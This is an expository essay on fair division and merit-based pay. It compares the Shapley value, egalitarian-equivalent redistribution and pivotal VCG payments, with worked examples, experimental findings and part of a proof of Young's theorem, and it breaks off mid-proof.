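# Paying agents by what they contribute: the Shapley value, egalitarian-equivalent redistribution and pivotal Vickrey-Clarke-Groves payments

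## Contribution, payoff and the three rules

The merit principle is the idea that people who contribute more to a common result should receive more of it. In economics it belongs to the theory of fair division, which studies how a group should share money, goods or costs among members with different claims. Three of the best-known rules in the field seem to follow the principle. Lloyd Shapley proposed the Shapley value in 1953 as a way to share the proceeds of cooperation. The egalitarian-equivalent rule for redistributing income goes back to work by Elisha Pazner and David Schmeidler in the 1970s. The pivotal mechanism, a method for making collective decisions using money payments, comes from papers that William Vickrey, Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves published between 1961 and 1973. The three rules measure contribution differently, so the same person can count as a large contributor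 under one and a small contributor under another.

The principle is much older. In Book V of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle treats the distribution of honour, money and other common goods as a separate kind of justice, and holds that awards should be "according to merit". He says quarrels start when equals get unequal shares or unequals get equal ones. His rule is that the ratio between two people's shares should equal the ratio between their merits. The rule does not define merit, and Aristotle recognises that people who agree that a just distribution follows merit in some sense still disagree about what merit is. Democrats identify it with the status of a free man, supporters of oligarchy with wealth or noble birth, and supporters of aristocracy with excellence.

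His easy case is a business partnership, where the partners should divide the common funds in proportion to what they put in. If one partner puts in 100 and the other 300, and there is 40 to hand out, they get 10 and 30. This is easy because the ledger already lists what each partner put in. Most joint work has no such ledger. When a singer and a pianist fill a hall that neither could fill alone, the ticket sales don't show how much of the money each of them brought in.

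Liu and Zeng (2025), in *Equity in Strategic Exchange*, name all three modern rules as instances of one merit principle. Their own subject is exchange without money, and they mention the older rules to show that rewards for contribution have a long history elsewhere in economics. Economists, they write, typically read the principle as a guideline that a person's reward should be proportional to her economic contribution to society. In plain terms, the rules pay as follows:

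- The Shapley value pays each agent the average amount by which her arrival raises what a group can produce, over all the orders in which the agents could arrive.
- The egalitarian-equivalent rule pays each agent what her effort would earn at a common reference talent, plus an equal share of the remainder.
- The pivotal mechanism charges each agent the loss that her presence causes the others, which leaves her with a net payoff equal to the surplus she adds to the whole group.

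The rules do resemble one another, but less closely than the word "proportional" suggests. Under the egalitarian-equivalent rule, an agent who makes no effort still gets an equal share of the remainder, so doubling one's effort does not in general double one's income. Liu and Zeng make the weaker claim that more effort under this rule always brings more income after tax.

They also say that effort measures an agent's contribution to society. This is a decision about what merit is, like the one that divided Aristotle's democrats from his oligarchs. Two farmers may work equally hard on equally good land and bring in different harvests because one is more skilled. The egalitarian-equivalent rule is designed to give both the same income. Fleurbaey and Bossert (1996), in *Redistribution and compensation*, describe the aim of such rules as removing the effect of "irrelevant" characteristics on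 income while preserving the effect of "relevant" ones. Here talent is irrelevant and effort is relevant. The Shapley value and the pivotal mechanism credit a person with whatever she adds, whether it comes from skill or effort.

### Games, marginal contributions and budgets

An allocation rule is a function that assigns every agent a payoff, or a bundle of goods, in each problem of a given class. An agent may be a person, a firm or a political party. Anyone who adopts a rule has to accept its answer to every problem in the class, and a rule that gives a pleasing answer to one problem may give an odd answer to another.

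The Shapley value applies to cooperative games. Serrano (2007), in *Cooperative Games*, starts from a finite set of agents, N, and calls every non-empty group of them a coalition. The simplest kind of game assigns each coalition S a number, v(S), called its worth, which is the total its members have to share if they work together. They can divide it freely because money transfers between them one to one. The model also assumes that outsiders cannot stop a coalition from reaching its worth. It leaves out how the members cooperate, which makes it very flexible. In one of Serrano's examples, the agents are parties in a parliament of 100 seats, and a coalition's worth is 1 if it can pass a law and 0 if it cannot.

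An agent's marginal contribution to a group is the amount by which her arrival raises the group's worth. If agent i joins the group S, her marginal contribution is

v(S together with i) − v(S).

An agent's contribution depends on who is already in the group. For example, a choir gains a good deal from its first pianist but very little from a second.

Conitzer (2009), in *Prediction Markets, Mechanism Design, and Cooperative Game Theory*, describes a direct way to turn these numbers into payoffs, which is to line the agents up in some order and pay each of them what she adds when she arrives. The payoffs sum to the worth of the full group because each payment is the increase in worth from one arrival to the next. But the division depends heavily on the order. Where there is no natural order, Conitzer suggests averaging the payoffs over all orders, which gives the Shapley value. Shapley (1967),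 in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, described it as an agent's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random".

Budget balance means that the payoffs add up to exactly what the agents have produced, so in a cooperative game they must sum to v(N). Game theorists usually call this requirement "efficiency", a name that Serrano finds imprecise. Sharing out all of v(N) satisfies the requirement but is still wasteful if two halves of the group would produce more apart than together.

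### Decisions, valuations and truthful reports

The pivotal mechanism starts with a decision that a group has to make. Each agent assigns a monetary value to every possible decision. A positive value is the most she would pay to get that decision, and a negative value is the least she would accept as compensation for it, with a minus sign. The efficient decision maximises the sum of these valuations. Suppose three neighbours are considering a street lamp. Net of their shares of the cost, the first values it at 30, the second at 20, and the third, whose bedroom it would light up all night, at −40. The sum is 10, compared with 0 for no lamp, so putting up the lamp is efficient.

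The worth of a group here is the highest total valuation its members could reach if they alone chose. Without the first neighbour, the other two would choose not to have the lamp and their total would be 0, so her marginal contribution is 10. Her payoff under the pivotal mechanism is also 10, because she values the lamp at 30 and pays 20, the net loss it causes the other two.

However, the neighbours' valuations are private, so someone has to ask for them, and the answers may be false. A mechanism is a procedure that collects reports from the agents and turns them into an outcome, including any payments. If the neighbours added up their reports and paid nothing, the third could claim a loss of 60, bring the sum down to −10 and keep her bedroom dark. A mechanism is strategy-proof if no agent can ever gain by lying, whatever the others report.

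The Shapley value takes the worth of every coalition as known, and the egalitarian-equivalent rule takes efforts and talents as known, so neither rule by itself relies on agents' reports. Either can be used in a mechanism where agents report this information, but then what they report can affect their own payoffs.

### Three workers

A small game shows why contribution is hard to pay for even when everybody knows all the facts. Three workers can produce the following amounts, alone and together:

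| Group | Worth |
|---|---|
| Worker 1 alone | 12 |
| Worker 2 alone | 6 |
| Worker 3 alone | 0 |
| Workers 1 and 2 | 24 |
| Workers 1 and 3 | 18 |
| Workers 2 and 3 | 6 |
| All three | 36 |

The agents should work together, because they produce 36 as a team and any way of splitting them up yields at most 24 in total. The remaining question is how to share the 36.

Worker 1 adds 12 if she works alone, 18 if she joins either worker 2 or worker 3, and 30 if she joins both. The size of her contribution therefore depends on the group she joins. One natural choice of group is all the other agents. An agent's marginal contribution to that group is her last-place contribution, which is how much the team would lose if she left.

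- Worker 1: 36 − 6 = 30
- Worker 2: 36 − 18 = 18
- Worker 3: 36 − 24 = 12

Worker 1 could truthfully tell the employer that output would fall by 30 without her. Workers 2 and 3 could truthfully say that it would fall by 18 and 12 without them, respectively. These amounts add up to 60, but total output is only 36.

Each claim is accurate, but together they exceed 36 because they count the gains from teamwork more than once. The workers' separate outputs account for 12 + 6 + 0 = 18 of the 36. Workers 1 and 2 produce 6 more as a pair than they do separately, and so do workers 1 and 3, while workers 2 and 3 gain nothing from each other. That makes 30, and the last 6 appears only when all three work together. A worker's last-place contribution includes every part that would vanish without her. Adding up the three claims therefore counts the separate outputs once (18), the gains of the pairs twice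 (24) and the gain of the full team three times (18), for a total of 60.

Paying players their last-place contributions can also distribute too little. In another of Serrano's examples, any two of three players form a majority and win a prize of 1. Any two players can win without the third, so every last-place contribution is 0 and none of the prize would be paid out.

Conitzer gives a similar case, in which three people supply information for a forecast. Two of them know the same thing and the third knows something else. Either piece of information alone raises the forecast probability of an event to 0.7, both together raise it to 0.9, and the event then happens. If the forecast started at 0.5 and its score is one minus the squared error, the information improves the score from 0.75 to 0.99, a gain of 0.24. Without the third person the score would be 0.91, so that person's last-place contribution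 is 0.99 − 0.91 = 0.08. The other two have last-place contributions of zero because each knows what the other knows, even though their information helped. Conitzer's pivotal scheme pays each person their last-place contribution, 0.08 in total, while his Shapley scheme pays out the full 0.24.

So last-place contributions add up to more than the total when people complement each other and less when they duplicate each other. They match the total only by coincidence or when nobody's work affects anybody else's. In the three-worker game, paying everyone her full last-place contribution requires another 24 from an outsider. A rule for this game must either measure contribution differently or give up budget balance.

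There are many other ways to measure contribution, and the choice matters a good deal to worker 3. Aristotle's partnership rule, with merit measured by what each worker produces alone, would divide the 36 in the ratio 12 to 6 to 0. Worker 3 would get nothing, though the team would lose a third of its output without her. Dividing the 36 in proportion to what each worker adds by joining last would give her 7.2.

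| | Worker 1 | Worker 2 | Worker 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output alone | 12 | 6 | 0 | 18 |
| Last-place contribution | 30 | 18 | 12 | 60 |
| 36 divided in proportion to output alone | 24 | 12 | 0 | 36 |
| 36 divided in proportion to last-place contribution | 18 | 10.8 | 7.2 | 36 |

The Shapley value balances the budget by averaging each worker's contribution over all orders of arrival, which gives the three workers 20, 11 and 5. The pivotal mechanism keeps each worker's payoff equal to their contribution when they arrive last, but gives up budget balance. The egalitarian-equivalent rule also balances the budget, but applying it requires knowing how hard each worker worked and how talented each one is, which the list of worths doesn't show.

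## What "those who contribute more should receive more" can mean

In the three-worker game, worker 1 contributes more than worker 3 on every measure in the table, so most people would agree that she should receive more. The agreement doesn't go very far. Worker 1 might be comparing her pay with worker 3's, or with her own pay last year, when she produced less. She might want a larger amount, or an amount in exact proportion. To keep these demands apart, write cᵢ for agent i's contribution on some fixed measure and xᵢ for her payoff, and let P and Q be two problems, such as two years in the same firm. The principle can then mean any of four things:

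- The ranking condition compares two agents in one problem: if cᵢ(P) ≥ cⱼ(P), then xᵢ(P) ≥ xⱼ(P).
- Monotonicity compares one agent across two problems: if cᵢ(P) ≥ cᵢ(Q), then xᵢ(P) ≥ xᵢ(Q).
- Proportionality fixes the size of the reward: xᵢ(P) = k(P) × cᵢ(P), with the same k(P) for every agent in the problem.
- Reward for effort puts effort in the place of product. If an agent's product is her talent times her effort eᵢ, the claim is that eᵢ ≥ eⱼ implies xᵢ ≥ xⱼ, whatever the two talents are.

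Small examples show that the ranking condition, monotonicity and proportionality are separate demands. Suppose a farm has a weekly bonus of 40 for its two fruit pickers, Ana and Ben, and measures contribution in crates. If the whole bonus goes to whoever picks more, the ranking condition holds but monotonicity fails. Ana gets 40 in the first week, when she picks 5 crates and Ben picks 4, but nothing in the second, when she picks 6 and Ben picks 7. Proportionality also fails, because Ana picks 6 of the 13 crates in the second week and receives none of the bonus.

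Now suppose the farm drops the bonus and pays Ana 2 per crate and Ben 1 per crate, because Ana is the owner's niece. Each of them earns more by picking more, so monotonicity holds. But Ana gets 10 for 5 crates while Ben gets 8 for 8 crates, which violates both the ranking condition and proportionality.

Dividing the bonus in proportion to crates breaks monotonicity. If Ana has 10 crates and Ben has 30, Ana gets a quarter of the 40, which is 10. If she goes up to 15 crates and Ben goes up to 85, her payment falls to 15% of the 40, which is 6. Proportionality implies the ranking condition as long as there is a gain to share and nobody's contribution is negative. With a loss to share, k is negative and the order reverses. If partners who put in 100 and 300 lose 40, their shares are −10 and −30, so the larger contributor gets the lower share.

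Monotonicity rules out any split of a fixed bonus that varies with the number of crates picked. It requires Ana's pay to be the same in any two weeks in which she picks the same number of crates, so her pay can depend only on her own crates. Ben's pay can likewise depend only on his. Since the two payments must always add up to 40, neither can change. A milder version of monotonicity, which holds everyone else's contribution fixed, allows the payments to vary. If Ben stays at 30 crates and Ana goes from 10 to 15, her part of the bonus rises from 10 to 13.33.

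In a cooperative game, an agent has a separate marginal contribution to each group she could join, so the comparisons need restating. *Fairness through the Lens of Cooperative Game Theory* (de Clippel and Rozen, 2019) calls agent i "more desirable" than agent j if replacing j with i would raise the worth of every team of two or more that includes j but not i. Its ranking condition then gives i strictly more than j. Equal division satisfies the weak ranking condition in the list above, but not this strict one. If one musician is better with the pianist and another is better with the drummer, neither is more desirable, and the condition does not determine which of them should be paid more.

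For comparisons across two games v and w, Aguiar, Pongou and colleagues (2018), in *An Index of Unfairness*, state the version that this report calls strong monotonicity:

if v(S together with i) − v(S) ≥ w(S together with i) − w(S) for every group S without i, then xᵢ(v) ≥ xᵢ(w).

### Merit criteria and reward criteria

Reward for effort has the same form as the ranking condition but measures merit differently. *Meritocracy as an End and as a Means* (Salonia, 2025) gives an example with four people. Each person's output is her bequest times her dedication, each of which is either 1 or 3.

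| Product | Low dedication | High dedication |
|---|---|---|
| Low bequest | 1 | 3 |
| High bequest | 3 | 9 |

If everyone keeps her own product, a less dedicated person with a large bequest gets 3, as much as a more dedicated person with a small one. Salonia's alternative evens out the bequests, which gives 2 to each less dedicated person and 6 to each more dedicated one. The total is still 16. Giving them 1 and 7 instead would keep the same total and also remove the influence of the bequest. Deciding that inheritance should not count therefore doesn't settle how much dedication should earn, and in richer models compensating for talent can conflict with rewarding effort.

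Salonia's general framework requires the user to specify two criteria. The merit criterion ranks people, or their actions, from less to more meritorious. The reward criterion, which may differ from person to person, ranks outcomes from less to more rewarding for that person. The reward could be money, a medal or the satisfaction of her preferences. A rule is meritocratic relative to the two criteria if greater merit brings at least as great a reward. Salonia suggests that many quarrels about meritocracy are really about which criteria to use.

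In the formal version, the merit criterion applies to people's preferences. One preference might count as more meritorious than another if it always takes less extra consumption to get its holder to work one more hour. Let f be the rule that turns everybody's preferences into an outcome. It is meritocratic if, whenever preference p is more meritorious than preference p′,

f(p, the others' preferences) is at least as rewarding for agent i as f(p′, the others' preferences).

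Salonia's informal summary, that more meritorious individuals are more rewarded, reads like the ranking condition. But the formula is the milder version of monotonicity, because it compares one person with herself and holds the others fixed. In the example of the bequests, when people keep what they produce, each earns more by being more dedicated, so the scheme passes a test of this form if merit means dedication. It fails the ranking condition, because equally dedicated people get different amounts.

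Some people value such a rule for its own sake, which Salonia calls meritocracy as an end. Others want to reward merit as a means to something else, such as higher output. Salonia describes this second view using a mechanism in which people choose actions, such as hours of work, and an outcome function turns the actions into an allocation. A separate merit criterion ranks the actions. The mechanism is meritocratic if, given what everyone else does, a person never gets a smaller reward by choosing a more meritorious action.

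Salonia's first result links the two views by matching every meritocracy as a means with a meritocracy as an end. A mechanism implements a rule if every Nash equilibrium (a set of choices from which nobody can gain by deviating alone) leads to the outcome the rule prescribes. Salonia shows that a mechanism implements a meritocratic rule exactly when the mechanism is itself meritocratic under some ranking of actions and that ranking agrees with the ranking of preferences. The rankings agree if people with more meritorious preferences choose the more meritorious actions.

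Nobody can therefore rank actions by merit without knowing the pay scheme. Working a ninth hour indicates a strong willingness to work if that hour pays the same as the other eight, but not if it pays ten times as much, because nearly everyone would then stay for it. Salonia concludes that "more effort is more meritorious" has no definite meaning until one says what effort leads to, and he would rather start from preferences.

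The equivalence means that the two views can support the same rules, but their reasons still differ. A manager who uses merit pay to raise output would drop it if flat wages raised it more, whereas someone who thinks that good workers deserve more would keep it. Durlauf (2026) makes a similar distinction in *Retrospective Versus Prospective Meritocracy*. Retrospective merit rests on a person's characteristics or past achievements, while prospective merit, which fits the manager's view, is her comparative contribution to some stated social objective.

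Salonia also examines what must be added to "more work is more merit" to get exact proportions. He adds scale invariance, under which merit rankings stay the same if everyone's hours double. These conditions still allow other rules. For example, sharing output in proportion to the squares of hours would give 10% and 90% to people who work 1 and 3 hours, and the same shares if they work 2 and 6. To reach exact proportionality, Salonia's proof uses a further step, in which a worker's share depends on other people's hours only through the total. As he points out about recent experiments, evidence that people want to reward longer hours therefore doesn't show that they want proportional pay.

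### Either worker, or both

So far we have taken the measure of contribution as given. Two jobs that each pay 12 show how much depends on which measure we choose. The first job is opening a locked door, which either of two locksmiths could do alone. The second is carrying a sofa upstairs, and it needs two movers working together.

| | Two locksmiths | Two movers |
|---|---|---|
| Worth of one alone | 12 | 0 |
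| Worth of both together | 12 | 12 |
| Last-place contributions | 0 and 0 | 12 and 12 |
| Average over both orders of arrival | 6 and 6 | 6 and 6 |

Judged by last-place contributions, neither locksmith contributed anything, even though the door is open, and each mover contributed the entire job. These numbers are no use for dividing the 12, but they are the right ones for an employer deciding whether to dismiss someone, because she would lose nothing by dismissing one locksmith and the whole job by dismissing one mover.

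The averages add up to 12 in both cases. Among the locksmiths, whoever arrives first adds 12 and the other adds nothing, while among the movers the second to arrive adds the 12. But the averages don't show this difference, which is what the employer cares about. They are also a weak argument for averaging, because any rule that pays out the full 12 and treats identical workers identically will give each worker 6.

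A less symmetric case separates the rules. In Moulin (2002), in *Fair Distribution*, a pianist called Teresa earns $50,000 a year on her own and a violinist called David earns $100,000. As a duo they make $210,000. Their last-place contributions are $110,000 and $160,000, which is $60,000 too much in total. Moulin gives three ways to divide the money:

| | Teresa | David |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion to what each earns alone | $70,000 | $140,000 |
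| Own earnings plus half of the gain | $80,000 | $130,000 |
| Equal shares, but nobody gets less than alone | $105,000 | $105,000 |

Averaging over the two orders of arrival gives the middle row. David contributes more on either measure, and no row gives him less than Teresa, so all three satisfy the weak ranking condition. For Moulin, the choice depends on how separable the two inputs are in the final product. Proportional division is plausible for a famous singer with an unknown accompanist, while equal shares suit partners whose contributions are no more separable than those of two hands clapping.

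### Who produced which part

Some people think that what workers contribute determines what they deserve. In the textbook model of a competitive labour market, a worker's wage equals her marginal product, the extra output from her labour. According to INET's *Are Our Earnings Really Our 'Just Deserts'?*, this equality supports the standard defence of unequal incomes, that people get what they put in.

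The defence works best when people produce separately. Moulin points out that John Locke's argument that I own the fruit of my labour gives a precise division only if my labour doesn't affect what yours produces. Two people fishing in the same lake don't meet that condition, since each fish one of them catches leaves one fewer for the other.

Amartya Sen made the objection general in his 1982 essay "Just Deserts". *Further rebuttal of just desert theory* (Bruenig 2012) quotes his argument that production is interdependent in almost all the usual cases, so there is no obvious way to assign a given amount of the output to one input. In the passage that Equitable Growth's *Morning Must Read* reprints, Sen grants that marginal products are "useful for deciding how to use additional resources" but denies that they show which resource produced what. For example, each mover has a marginal product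 of 12 given that the other is there, but we can't determine which mover produced which part of the 12.

Dividing the output evenly among the participants doesn't recover the missing fact either. In *Five mistakes in moral mathematics*, Parfit (1984) rejects what he calls the share-of-the-total view, which credits each participant with a fixed fraction of what the group achieves. One of his cases, retold in Philosophy Now, has the same structure as the movers example. A hundred people will die unless four rescuers all join a mission, but one of the four could instead save fifty people elsewhere alone. Her share of the mission is 25 lives, so on this view she should save the fifty, and if she does, the hundred die.

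In a companion case, a fifth person can join a mission that already has enough rescuers. Under the share view, she gets credit for 20 lives, though she saves nobody by going. Parfit concludes that she should consider the difference her act would make. That is good advice for choosing what to do, but it doesn't divide the credit afterwards, because when only the four necessary rescuers go, each makes a difference of all 100 lives.

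Each locksmith individually made a difference of 0, even though together they made all the difference. Parfit at first thought that people should sometimes consider the effects of what they do together. He withdrew this claim in a draft, *What We Together Do* (Parfit 1988), where he writes that they never need to.

Sen was reviewing a book by the economist Peter Bauer, who replied in The New York Review of Books. Bauer denied having said that people get their just deserts in an open society. He claimed that people normally earn their incomes rather than extract them from others, and that it is "by no means obvious" why higher incomes for those who produce more should be unjust. He also complained that Sen had not stated his own criterion for judging incomes, including how he would treat joint production. This complaint is fair, because someone has to receive the money from the sofa even if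 it is unclear who produced it.

The best reply to Sen is to concede that there is no fact about which part of a joint output each person produced, and to defend a division on other grounds. Aguiar and colleagues do this for the Shapley value. They list three ideals: equally productive agents get equal pay, the organisation pays out its whole output, and nobody's pay falls when her marginal contributions rise. Peyton Young proved in 1985 that the Shapley value is the only rule that meets all three. Someone who accepts these ideals can pay each mover 6 without believing that each produced half of the result.

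Accepting this reply means giving up the simple idea that workers get back what they made. It also makes pay depend on groups that never formed, such as Teresa's solo career in the year she spent with the duo. But Sen's objection is weaker against some versions of the principle than others. Proportionality requires an amount for each person's contribution, while the ranking condition and monotonicity require only comparisons, which can often be made without dividing the output among the workers. If a team would do better with i than with j whoever else is in it, then i contributes more than j in a clear sense, even though nobody can say how much of the output is due to i.

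### Unearned talent

Another objection is that contributions, even if they can be measured, don't make people deserving. John Rawls argued in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that people don't deserve their natural talents, any more than they deserve to be born into a rich family. If a skilled farmer did nothing to earn her skill, it is hard to see why she should be paid for the larger harvest it produces. Salonia connects this worry with the "control principle", under which people's desert should depend only on what they are responsible for, and they are responsible only for what is in their power.

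Desert theorists usually answer, as Robert Nozick did in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), that a person can deserve something on a basis she does not herself deserve. A sprinter with lucky genes can still deserve the medal for running fastest. If every basis of desert had to be deserved on some further basis, that basis would have to be deserved too, and so on, and nobody would ever deserve anything.

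The reply also applies to people who want to pay for effort alone. Rawls thought that people's willingness to make an effort depends on their family and social circumstances. If unearned causes disqualify talent as a basis for pay, they seem to disqualify a good part of effort too. Those who would pay only for effort then have to explain why choosing to work hard is different from being good at the work. One possible answer is that people can at least respond to a reward for effort.

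Nozick successfully defends the possibility of desert, but he doesn't show that someone who deserves a medal also deserves a higher income. We can agree that the skilled farmer deserves credit for her harvest and still disagree about how much more money she should get than her neighbour, or whether she should get any more at all.

### What people judge fair

Experiments can show which versions of the principle people apply, but not whether talent or effort deserves a reward. De Clippel and Rozen asked participants at Brown University to divide money among three others. The participants' decisions did not affect their own pay. In one problem, three musicians can earn $900 as a trio. Musicians 1 and 2 can earn $800 as a duo, 1 and 3 can earn $600, and 2 and 3 can earn $400. Nobody can perform alone.

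The last-place contributions here are $500, $300 and $100, which happen to add up to $900. The Shapley value gives $400, $300 and $200, halfway between those amounts and an equal split. The 85 people who saw the problem in this form gave the musicians $374, $296 and $231 on average. They took account of what each musician added, but they divided the money more equally than either measure of contribution would.

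The full experiment had 286 decision makers and seven such problems. For 89 of them, the recipients had earned baskets of objects by answering quiz questions, and a combination of baskets was worth money if the objects matched, like a left and a right shoe. For another 112, the experimenters handed out the same baskets at random. The remaining 85 read about the musicians, whose decisions were hypothetical. De Clippel and Rozen dropped 12 people who divided unequally when all three recipients were interchangeable, and found that one formula fitted the average choices of the other 274 very well:

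payoff = δ × Shapley value + (1 − δ) × equal share.

The weight δ on the Shapley value was 0.37 with the quiz, 0.37 without it and 0.61 for the musicians. The tendency towards equal division is clearest when one recipient adds nothing to any group. In one problem, recipients 1 and 2 together produced $60 and recipient 3 added nothing. The Shapley value would give them $30, $30 and $0, but participants in the quiz version gave $24.30, $24.36 and $11.34.

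Average payments followed the ranking condition throughout: more desirable recipients got more. De Clippel and Rozen also compared problems in which some groups became more productive and found that the members' payments rose. This evidence for monotonicity is weaker than it looks, because the total to be divided also rose in each comparison, so people who always split equally would have passed the test.

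The weight was the same whether recipients had earned their baskets or got them by luck. People may not care where productivity comes from, or they may not have known how hard the quiz was and so couldn't tell how much effort the baskets had taken.

In *Shallow Meritocracy*, Andre (2023) hired online workers to look up email addresses and set their pay by lottery at either $0.50 or $0.10 per task. Then 653 adults, chosen to resemble the US population, decided how to divide the earnings of pairs with one high-rate and one low-rate worker in a range of scenarios. They could see how many tasks each worker had completed. When both had completed 25 tasks, the low-rate worker had earned only 17% of the pair's money, but participants gave that worker about 40% on average. So they mostly paid for effort, measured in tasks, and corrected for the luck of the rate.

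The main test was about a less direct effect of luck, its effect on how much people work. In one condition the workers learned their rates only after finishing, so both had faced the same incentives. In the other they knew their rates from the start, and the low rate discouraged work. Workers did 16.8 tasks on average when they knew they had the high rate and 5.0 when they knew they had the low one. If participants wanted to correct for this, they should have given the low-rate worker a larger share of the money in the second condition. Participants gave him 43.6% in that condition, against 44.1% when the workers hadn't known their rates. The 95% confidence interval rules out a correction of more than 0.8 percentage points.

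The participants estimated fairly accurately that the high rate multiplied output by 3.46, when the true figure was 3.33. But they did not know how the particular worker they were judging would have responded to it. In a follow-up with 945 people, Andre told some that the low-rate worker would have matched his partner at the high rate, and others that he would not have worked any harder. The first group gave him 9.7 percentage points more than the second.

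Even with that information, people disagreed. Andre estimates that 40% reward the work people actually did, 28% reward the work they would have done in equal circumstances, 16% leave the original earnings alone and 15% always split equally. Salonia's argument favours the 28%, since he thinks merit lies in a person's willingness to work rather than in the hours a particular pay scheme induces her to work, which the 40% treat as merit.

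Andre found the same attitude in stories about ordinary life. In one of them, an employee doesn't work hard for a promotion because his racist boss would never promote him anyway, while a white colleague works hard and gets it. 81% of readers called the circumstances unfair, but 96% considered the unequal outcome fair.

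## The Shapley value: paying the average marginal contribution

The participants in de Clippel and Rozen's experiment stopped partway between equal shares and the Shapley value, which rewards contributions alone. To compute the value for the three workers from the first section, we average what each of them adds over the six orders in which they can arrive:

| Order of arrival | Worker 1 adds | Worker 2 adds | Worker 3 adds |
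|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 1, 3, 2 | 12 | 18 | 6 |
| 2, 1, 3 | 18 | 6 | 12 |
| 2, 3, 1 | 30 | 6 | 0 |
| 3, 1, 2 | 18 | 18 | 0 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 30 | 6 | 0 |
| Average | 20 | 11 | 5 |

Every row adds up to 36, so the averages do too, and the budget balances.

Listing the orders soon becomes impractical, since ten agents can arrive in 3,628,800 of them. But agent i adds the same amount in every order that puts the same group S ahead of her. The members of S can arrive in |S|! orders and the agents after her in (n − |S| − 1)! orders, where n is the number of agents. Her Shapley value is therefore

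φᵢ(v) = the sum, over all groups S without i, of [|S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S together with i) − v(S)].

With three agents, the weights are 1/3 for the empty group, 1/6 for each single colleague and 1/3 for the pair of colleagues. Worker 1 gets 12/3 + 18/6 + 18/6 + 30/3 = 20, as in the table. With n agents, each group size has a total weight of 1/n, split equally among the groups of that size. In a firm of 100 people, what a person adds by joining last has a weight of only 1%.

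The proofs below rely on a second way to compute the value, which *Priority-regarding Shapley values* (Abe and Nakada, 2017) builds from unanimity games. The unanimity game of a group T has worth 1 for every group that includes all of T and worth 0 for every other group. Any game can be written in exactly one way as a sum of unanimity games, each multiplied by a number called the dividend of its group. The dividend of T is what T produces beyond the sum of the dividends of all the smaller groups inside it. The three workers' dividends are the pieces we counted in the first section: 12 for worker 1, 6 for worker 2, 6 for the pair 1 and 2, 6 for the pair 1 and 3, and 6 for the full team.

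The Shapley value splits each dividend equally among the members of its group. Worker 1 gets 12 + 3 + 3 + 2 = 20, worker 2 gets 6 + 3 + 2 = 11, and worker 3 gets 3 + 2 = 5.

### Shapley's axioms

Shapley wasn't trying to find out what people deserve. Shapley (1953), in *A value for n-person games*, wanted to know how much the prospect of playing a game is worth to a player, so that the theory could handle situations in which one game leads to another. He started from three axioms, which Sobolev, in *Shapley value*, an encyclopedia entry, states as follows:

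- Efficiency: if nobody outside the group T adds anything to any group, the payoffs of T's members add up to v(T).
- Symmetry: if the agents swap names, their payoffs swap in the same way.
- Additivity: an agent's payoff in the sum of two games is the sum of her payoffs in the two games.

The efficiency axiom requires the payoffs of all agents to add up to v(N). Game theorists call an agent who adds nothing to any group a null player. If agent i is a null player, the axiom also requires the payoffs of everyone else to add up to v(N), so i receives nothing.

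These axioms determine the payoffs uniquely. In the unanimity game for a coalition T, multiplied by a dividend of 6, agents outside T are null players and get nothing, while the members of T are interchangeable and must share the 6 equally. Every game is a sum of games like this one, so by additivity the payoffs in any game must be the equal shares of the dividends we just computed.

Additivity makes sense for Shapley's question, because the prospect of playing two unrelated games should be worth the sum of the prospects of playing each. It is harder to defend as a principle of fairness. If the three workers run a bakery and a delivery service, additivity prevents them from using the delivery money to make up for a very unequal division of the bakery money. It also excludes any scheme that pays equal shares up to a certain total and rewards contribution only above it. Such schemes may be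 unfair, but one would need to argue for that instead of assuming it.

### Who gets more than whom

The Shapley value satisfies the ranking condition in the sense that agent i gets at least as much as agent j if i adds at least as much as j to every group that contains neither of them.

To prove it, we pair each order of arrival with the order in which i and j swap places, then compare what i adds in the first order with what j adds in the second.

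- If i comes before j in the first order, she joins some group S that contains neither of them. In the second order j joins the same S. By assumption, i adds at least as much.
- If i comes after j in the first order, she completes a group made up of S, j and herself. In the second order j completes the same group, starting from S and i. Since S with i is worth at least as much as S with j, less is missing when j arrives, so again i adds at least as much.

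Every order has exactly one partner, so i's average is at least as high as j's. Collecting the terms also gives the exact difference in pay:

φᵢ(v) − φⱼ(v) = the sum, over all groups S without i and j, of [|S|! × (n − |S| − 2)! / (n − 1)!] × [v(S together with i) − v(S together with j)].

For workers 1 and 2, there are two groups, the empty group and worker 3 alone, each with a weight of 1/2. Worker 1 adds 12 − 6 = 6 more than worker 2 to the empty group and 18 − 6 = 12 more to worker 3, so she gets 3 + 6 = 9 more than worker 2. All the weights are positive, so if i adds more than j to at least one group and less to none, i gets strictly more.

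The condition requires i to be at least as good as j in every group, and the number of comparisons doubles with each extra agent, from 2 with three agents to 256 with ten. In many pairs, each agent will do worse than the other in at least one group. Suppose Ivo earns 10 whether he plays alone or with a pianist, while Jan earns nothing alone but 16 with the pianist. Neither dominates the other, and the Shapley value gives Ivo 5 − 3 = 2 more than Jan. If Jan and the pianist could earn 24 together, the Shapley value would give Jan 2 more than Ivo.

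In such cases, who gets more depends on how the contributions are averaged. Suppose there are two accompanists. Ivo earns 6 more than Jan when each plays alone, Jan earns 5 more than Ivo with either accompanist, and they earn the same with both. The Shapley value weights these four comparisons by 1/3, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/3, so Ivo gets 2 − 5/3 = 1/3 more than Jan. The Banzhaf index, which comes from the study of voting power, gives every group the same weight, so Jan gets 1 more than Ivo.

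One reason to prefer Shapley's weights is that the Banzhaf index doesn't always share out the whole worth, as Funaki, Koriyama and Nakada (2026) point out in *A Characterization of Egalitarian and Proportional Sharing Principles*. It gives the three workers 19.5, 10.5 and 4.5, which leaves 1.5 of the 36 unpaid. This matters for the budget, but it gives Jan no reason to think that Ivo contributed more.

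### Young's theorem

Peyton Young's theorem, discussed in the reply to Sen, uses strong monotonicity instead of additivity. *Monotonic solutions of cooperative games* (1985) shows that only the Shapley value satisfies strong monotonicity, budget balance and symmetry.

The Shapley value satisfies strong monotonicity because an agent's pay is an average of her marginal contributions with fixed weights, so it can't fall when none of them falls. More surprisingly, no other rule meets all three conditions. The proof shows that any rule meeting them must pay the Shapley value, first in the simplest games and then in games built from more and more unanimity games.

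1. Suppose an agent's marginal contributions are the same in two games. Then they are at least as high in the first as in the second, and also the other way round. Strong monotonicity applies in both directions, so her pay must be the same in both games.
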